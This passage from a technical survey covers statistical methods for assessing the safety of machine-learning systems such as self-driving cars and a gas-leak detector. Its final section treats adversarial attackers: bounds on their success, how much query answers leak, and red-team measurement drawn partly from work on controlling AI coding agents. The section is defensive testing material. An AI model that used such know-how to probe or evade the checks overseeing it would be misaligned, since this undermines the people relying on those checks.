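Popov, who objected to giving a car a single failure rate, has also proposed a way to update rates during use. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) uses records of miles and accidents instead of the appearance of images. Each car reports how far it drove and how many accidents it had in each driving condition, and the manufacturer pools the reports. Each car then combines the fleet's accident rates with its own mix of conditions.

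The shares of the conditions have a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories. If condition i has a prior weight of aᵢ and the car has driven Nᵢ miles in it, its expected share is (aᵢ + Nᵢ) / Σ(aⱼ + Nⱼ). The accident probability in each condition has a beta prior, which Popov updates with the fleet's miles and accidents. The car's expected accident probability per mile is the sum, over all conditions, of each condition's expected share times its mean accident probability.

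Popov's example is again five cars that drive 100 miles each. One drives 7 of its miles in the most dangerous condition and another drives 45. In a second version, the latter car has two accidents, one of them in that condition. Popov's priors and mileages give these expected accident probabilities per mile:

| | Car with 7 dangerous miles | Car with 45 dangerous miles | Fleet average |
|---|---|---|---|
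| No accidents, each car's own data | 0.0021 | 0.0030 | |
| No accidents, pooled accident rates | 0.0019 | 0.0026 | 0.0025 |
| Two accidents, each car's own data | 0.0021 | 0.0040 | |
| Two accidents, pooled accident rates | 0.0022 | 0.0034 | 0.0032 |

If the safety claim were a limit of 0.0033, the fleet average would meet it after the two accidents, but the car that drives mostly in dangerous conditions would not. The manufacturer could then warn that car's owner instead of recalling the whole fleet. A company with many gas plants could check each plant in the same way. It would pool data from all its plants to estimate the rates of missed leaks by day and by night, then weight the two rates by each plant's share of night leaks.

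This method gives a failure probability, which SafeML does not. But it requires someone to name the relevant conditions in advance and each car to identify correctly which one it is in. Its estimate also updates only after accidents or a great deal of driving. The example is invented because Popov found no public accident data with enough detail.

### Lowering confidence at the first warning

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a way to react to errors before they cause an accident. The method attaches a measured warning sign to a claim in the safety case. In the paper's example, the claim is that a detector finds traffic cones at roadworks well enough. The detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in tests. In a driving simulator, a frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half the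 nearby cones, and a program adds up the results over each window of ten frames.

After each window, the program adds the new counts to the old ones. It then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. If two of the ten frames are violations, adding the counts alone would lower the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. If the second step then moves 2/12 of the belief to disbelief, the belief drops to 0.80 and recovers slowly over later windows without violations.

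Herd and Heinemann chose this strong reaction deliberately and state that it is not a Bayesian update. A belief of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that the detector misses a fifth of the cones, and engineers cannot enter it in a fault tree. It works better as an alarm that signals when an operator should reduce speed, add human supervision or collect new training data.

The program also needs the cones' actual positions. A simulator can supply these, but on a real road nobody records the cones that the detector missed. A frame with no cones counts as a success, so an hour on an empty road raises confidence that the detector can find cones. At the gas plant, where almost every hour passes without a leak, the same rule would raise confidence for years without a single demand.

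### What a test record is worth after retraining

Developers will often respond to an alarm by retraining the model. Under IEC 61508, the old version's record then no longer counts as evidence. Salako and colleagues find this too strict, because small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do. Salako and Muhammad restrict their own results to the time between significant updates, unless the assessor uses a model that allows for the change.

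Zhao and colleagues developed such a model with conservative Bayesian inference. Let φ be the assessor's confidence that new version B is no worse than old version A. As before, a is the prior confidence that A meets its design goal e, and b is the claimed limit. After m successes of A and n of B, the lowest possible confidence that B meets b is very nearly

G / [G + (1 − a)(1 − b)^(m+n) + (1 − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ], where G = (φ + a − 1)(1 − e)^(m+n).

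The last term represents the possibility that A was almost perfect and the update made it worse. A's successes do not reduce this term.

The example continues the self-driving car example, where 69 million miles without a death were enough to show that version A was as safe as human drivers. The last column of the table applies the formula to the earlier claim of 0.001 with a goal of 0.0001, after version A has passed 830 demands.

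| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B needs without a death | Further failure-free demands B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | about 240 |
| 80% | 170 million | about 2,190 |

At 80%, B needs far more miles than A did, because the assessor had 90% confidence that A met a very strict goal but knows only that B is probably no worse than A. If φ is 10% or less in this example, A's record is of no use and the worst-case confidence in B is always zero.

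A very long record for A can also increase the number of tests B needs. With φ at 99%, B needs no tests of its own if A has passed between about 1,150 and 15,400 demands, but it needs about 3,840 if A has passed 50,000. Such a long run suggests that A was nearly perfect, so B could more easily be worse than A.

Much therefore depends on what could justify a φ of 99%. Salako and colleagues list several grounds, such as better development methods, repairs of known defects and an added safety monitor. For the gas plant, the strongest of these is a monitor that can also close the valve, because adding it can only shrink the set of missed leaks. Retraining could make the detector miss leaks it used to catch. A company that had retrained its detector 20 times without making it worse could claim, with 95% confidence, only that at least 86% of retrainings are harmless. To claim 99% with the same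 confidence, it would need 299 retrainings, all harmless.

Running both versions on the same recorded leaks is a sensible check, but it saves few tests. B's PFD is at most A's PFD plus the probability that B misses a leak that A detects. Showing that this second probability is below 0.0046 takes 650 leaks, as many as testing B on its own.

### Earning wider use through safe operation

The formula for a new version also applies to an unchanged car in a new city, which is a common situation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis were open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty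 makes large-scale use hard to justify. Expansion in stages is partly a response to this problem.

Strigini (2025) gives an example from aviation. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger on a new type's first flight then faces an accident risk of about 10⁻³, nearly all of it from the chance that the type is a bad one. After 1,000 safe flights that chance is much smaller, because a bad type would almost certainly have crashed by then, and the risk on the next flight falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the bad types' accident probability is unknown and could be anything above that of the good types, the risk after 1,000 safe flights could be as high as about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

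Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this into a rule for expanding a fleet. They ask how much further operation a safe record supports at a chosen confidence, and call the answer the confidence horizon. Let P be the prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults at all. After a period without a mishap, the confidence that a further period k times as long will also be free of mishaps is at least the lowest value of

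[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

for any x between 0 and 1, where x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived so far. For 95% confidence this gives:

| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Further operation supported, as a multiple of past operation | Further calendar time if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.82 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.92 | 5 | 1.45 |

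A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner because more vehicles accumulate operating time faster. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a fleet on a closed site such as a mine, with P = 0.92. Five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, which supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation. The same five vehicles would take ten years to accumulate that time. If the owner adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet reaches it in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months.

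Few people would claim a 50% chance that a trained detector has no faults. Bishop and colleagues also allow a weaker prior, that the PFD is below some very small value. Suppose the gas plant's engineers are 50% confident that the detector's PFD is at most 0.0001, and it has found all 650 representative staged leaks. They can then be about 94% confident that it will find all of the next 130 leaks. If 100 plants use the detector and each has one leak every ten years, those 130 leaks would occur over 13 years.

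This seems a useful way to limit risk, provided that neither the model nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues think that condition is realistic for vehicles in mines and factories, but not yet for cars on public roads, because manufacturers update their software often. For those cars, they would need a convincing argument that each update made the car no worse. A single mishap also destroys all the confidence. They consider this reasonable early in a car's life, but not once the fleet is so large that a few accidents are inevitable.

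The rule cannot justify the first stage either, because with no past operation the horizon is zero unless prior confidence already meets the required level. The people exposed to the first vehicles therefore rely entirely on other evidence, such as simulation and closed-track tests.

### When someone chooses the inputs

An attacker who searches for failures replaces the operational profile with their own. In the sum Σ tᵢqᵢ, the attacker chooses the shares tᵢ and puts them all on the worst type. An attacker who knows only that the detector is weak at night faces a PFD of 0.02 instead of 0.00195. An attacker who knows that it always misses white plumes against snow can wait for snow and succeed every time, even if the average failure probability is one in a million.

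Engineers can still bound the success of a specified attacker, meaning one with stated knowledge, abilities and number of tries. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), on extracting training data from language models, proves a simple rule. If no single try succeeds with a probability above p, whatever the attacker has learned from earlier tries, then n tries succeed with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

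If an attacker's chance of success on each try is at most p = 0.01, the chance that at least one try succeeds is at most 9.6% over ten tries and 63% over 100. Justifying p is the hard part, because an attacker who sees the result of each try usually gets better.

The value of that feedback is also limited. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) considers an attacker who may ask q yes-or-no questions before trying to defeat a check that depends on a secret. There are at most 2^q possible series of answers, and each leads to one final attack. If every attack fixed in advance works with probability at most ρ, the attacker therefore succeeds with probability at most 2^q × ρ. For ρ = 0.000001, ten answers raise this bound to about 0.001, and twenty raise it above 1, where it guarantees nothing. The bound does not help if the attacker has a copy of the model and the check has no secret.

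An attacker needs more queries when each answer reveals less. According to *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), which studies language models, the number of queries needed to learn a hidden yes-or-no property with error ε grows as log₂(1/ε) divided by the information in each answer. For an error of 1%, that is roughly seven queries at one bit per answer, or about 660 at a hundredth of a bit. The gas plant should therefore not let outsiders see the detector's confidence scores, or even whether it has detected a test plume.

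When p can't be derived from theory, a team of testers can play the attacker and measure the success rate. *Cortex* (2026), a report on controlling AI coding agents, treats an attack that adapts over several passes as one trial with a fixed budget, and warns that correlated attempts make the usual confidence interval less reliable. If the testers at the gas plant get ten tries per attack, 299 independent attacks without a success show at 95% confidence that this kind of attacker succeeds in less than 1% of attacks. This takes up to 2,990 tries, and relabeled versions of the same attack don't count as independent.

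*Cortex* also distinguishes a success rate pooled over all attempts from an average of the success rates for each case. Suppose the testers attack one camera position 90 times without success and another ten times with five successes. The pooled rate is 5% and the average is 25%, but a real attacker would choose the second position and succeed half the time. For a claim about attackers, the engineers should report the success rate at the worst position.

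Even then, the figure should not go into the detector's PFD. Engineers can use past records to estimate how often accidental leaks occur, but the number of attacks depends partly on how well they work. An attacker who finds one plume that the detector misses can reuse it at every plant with the same model.
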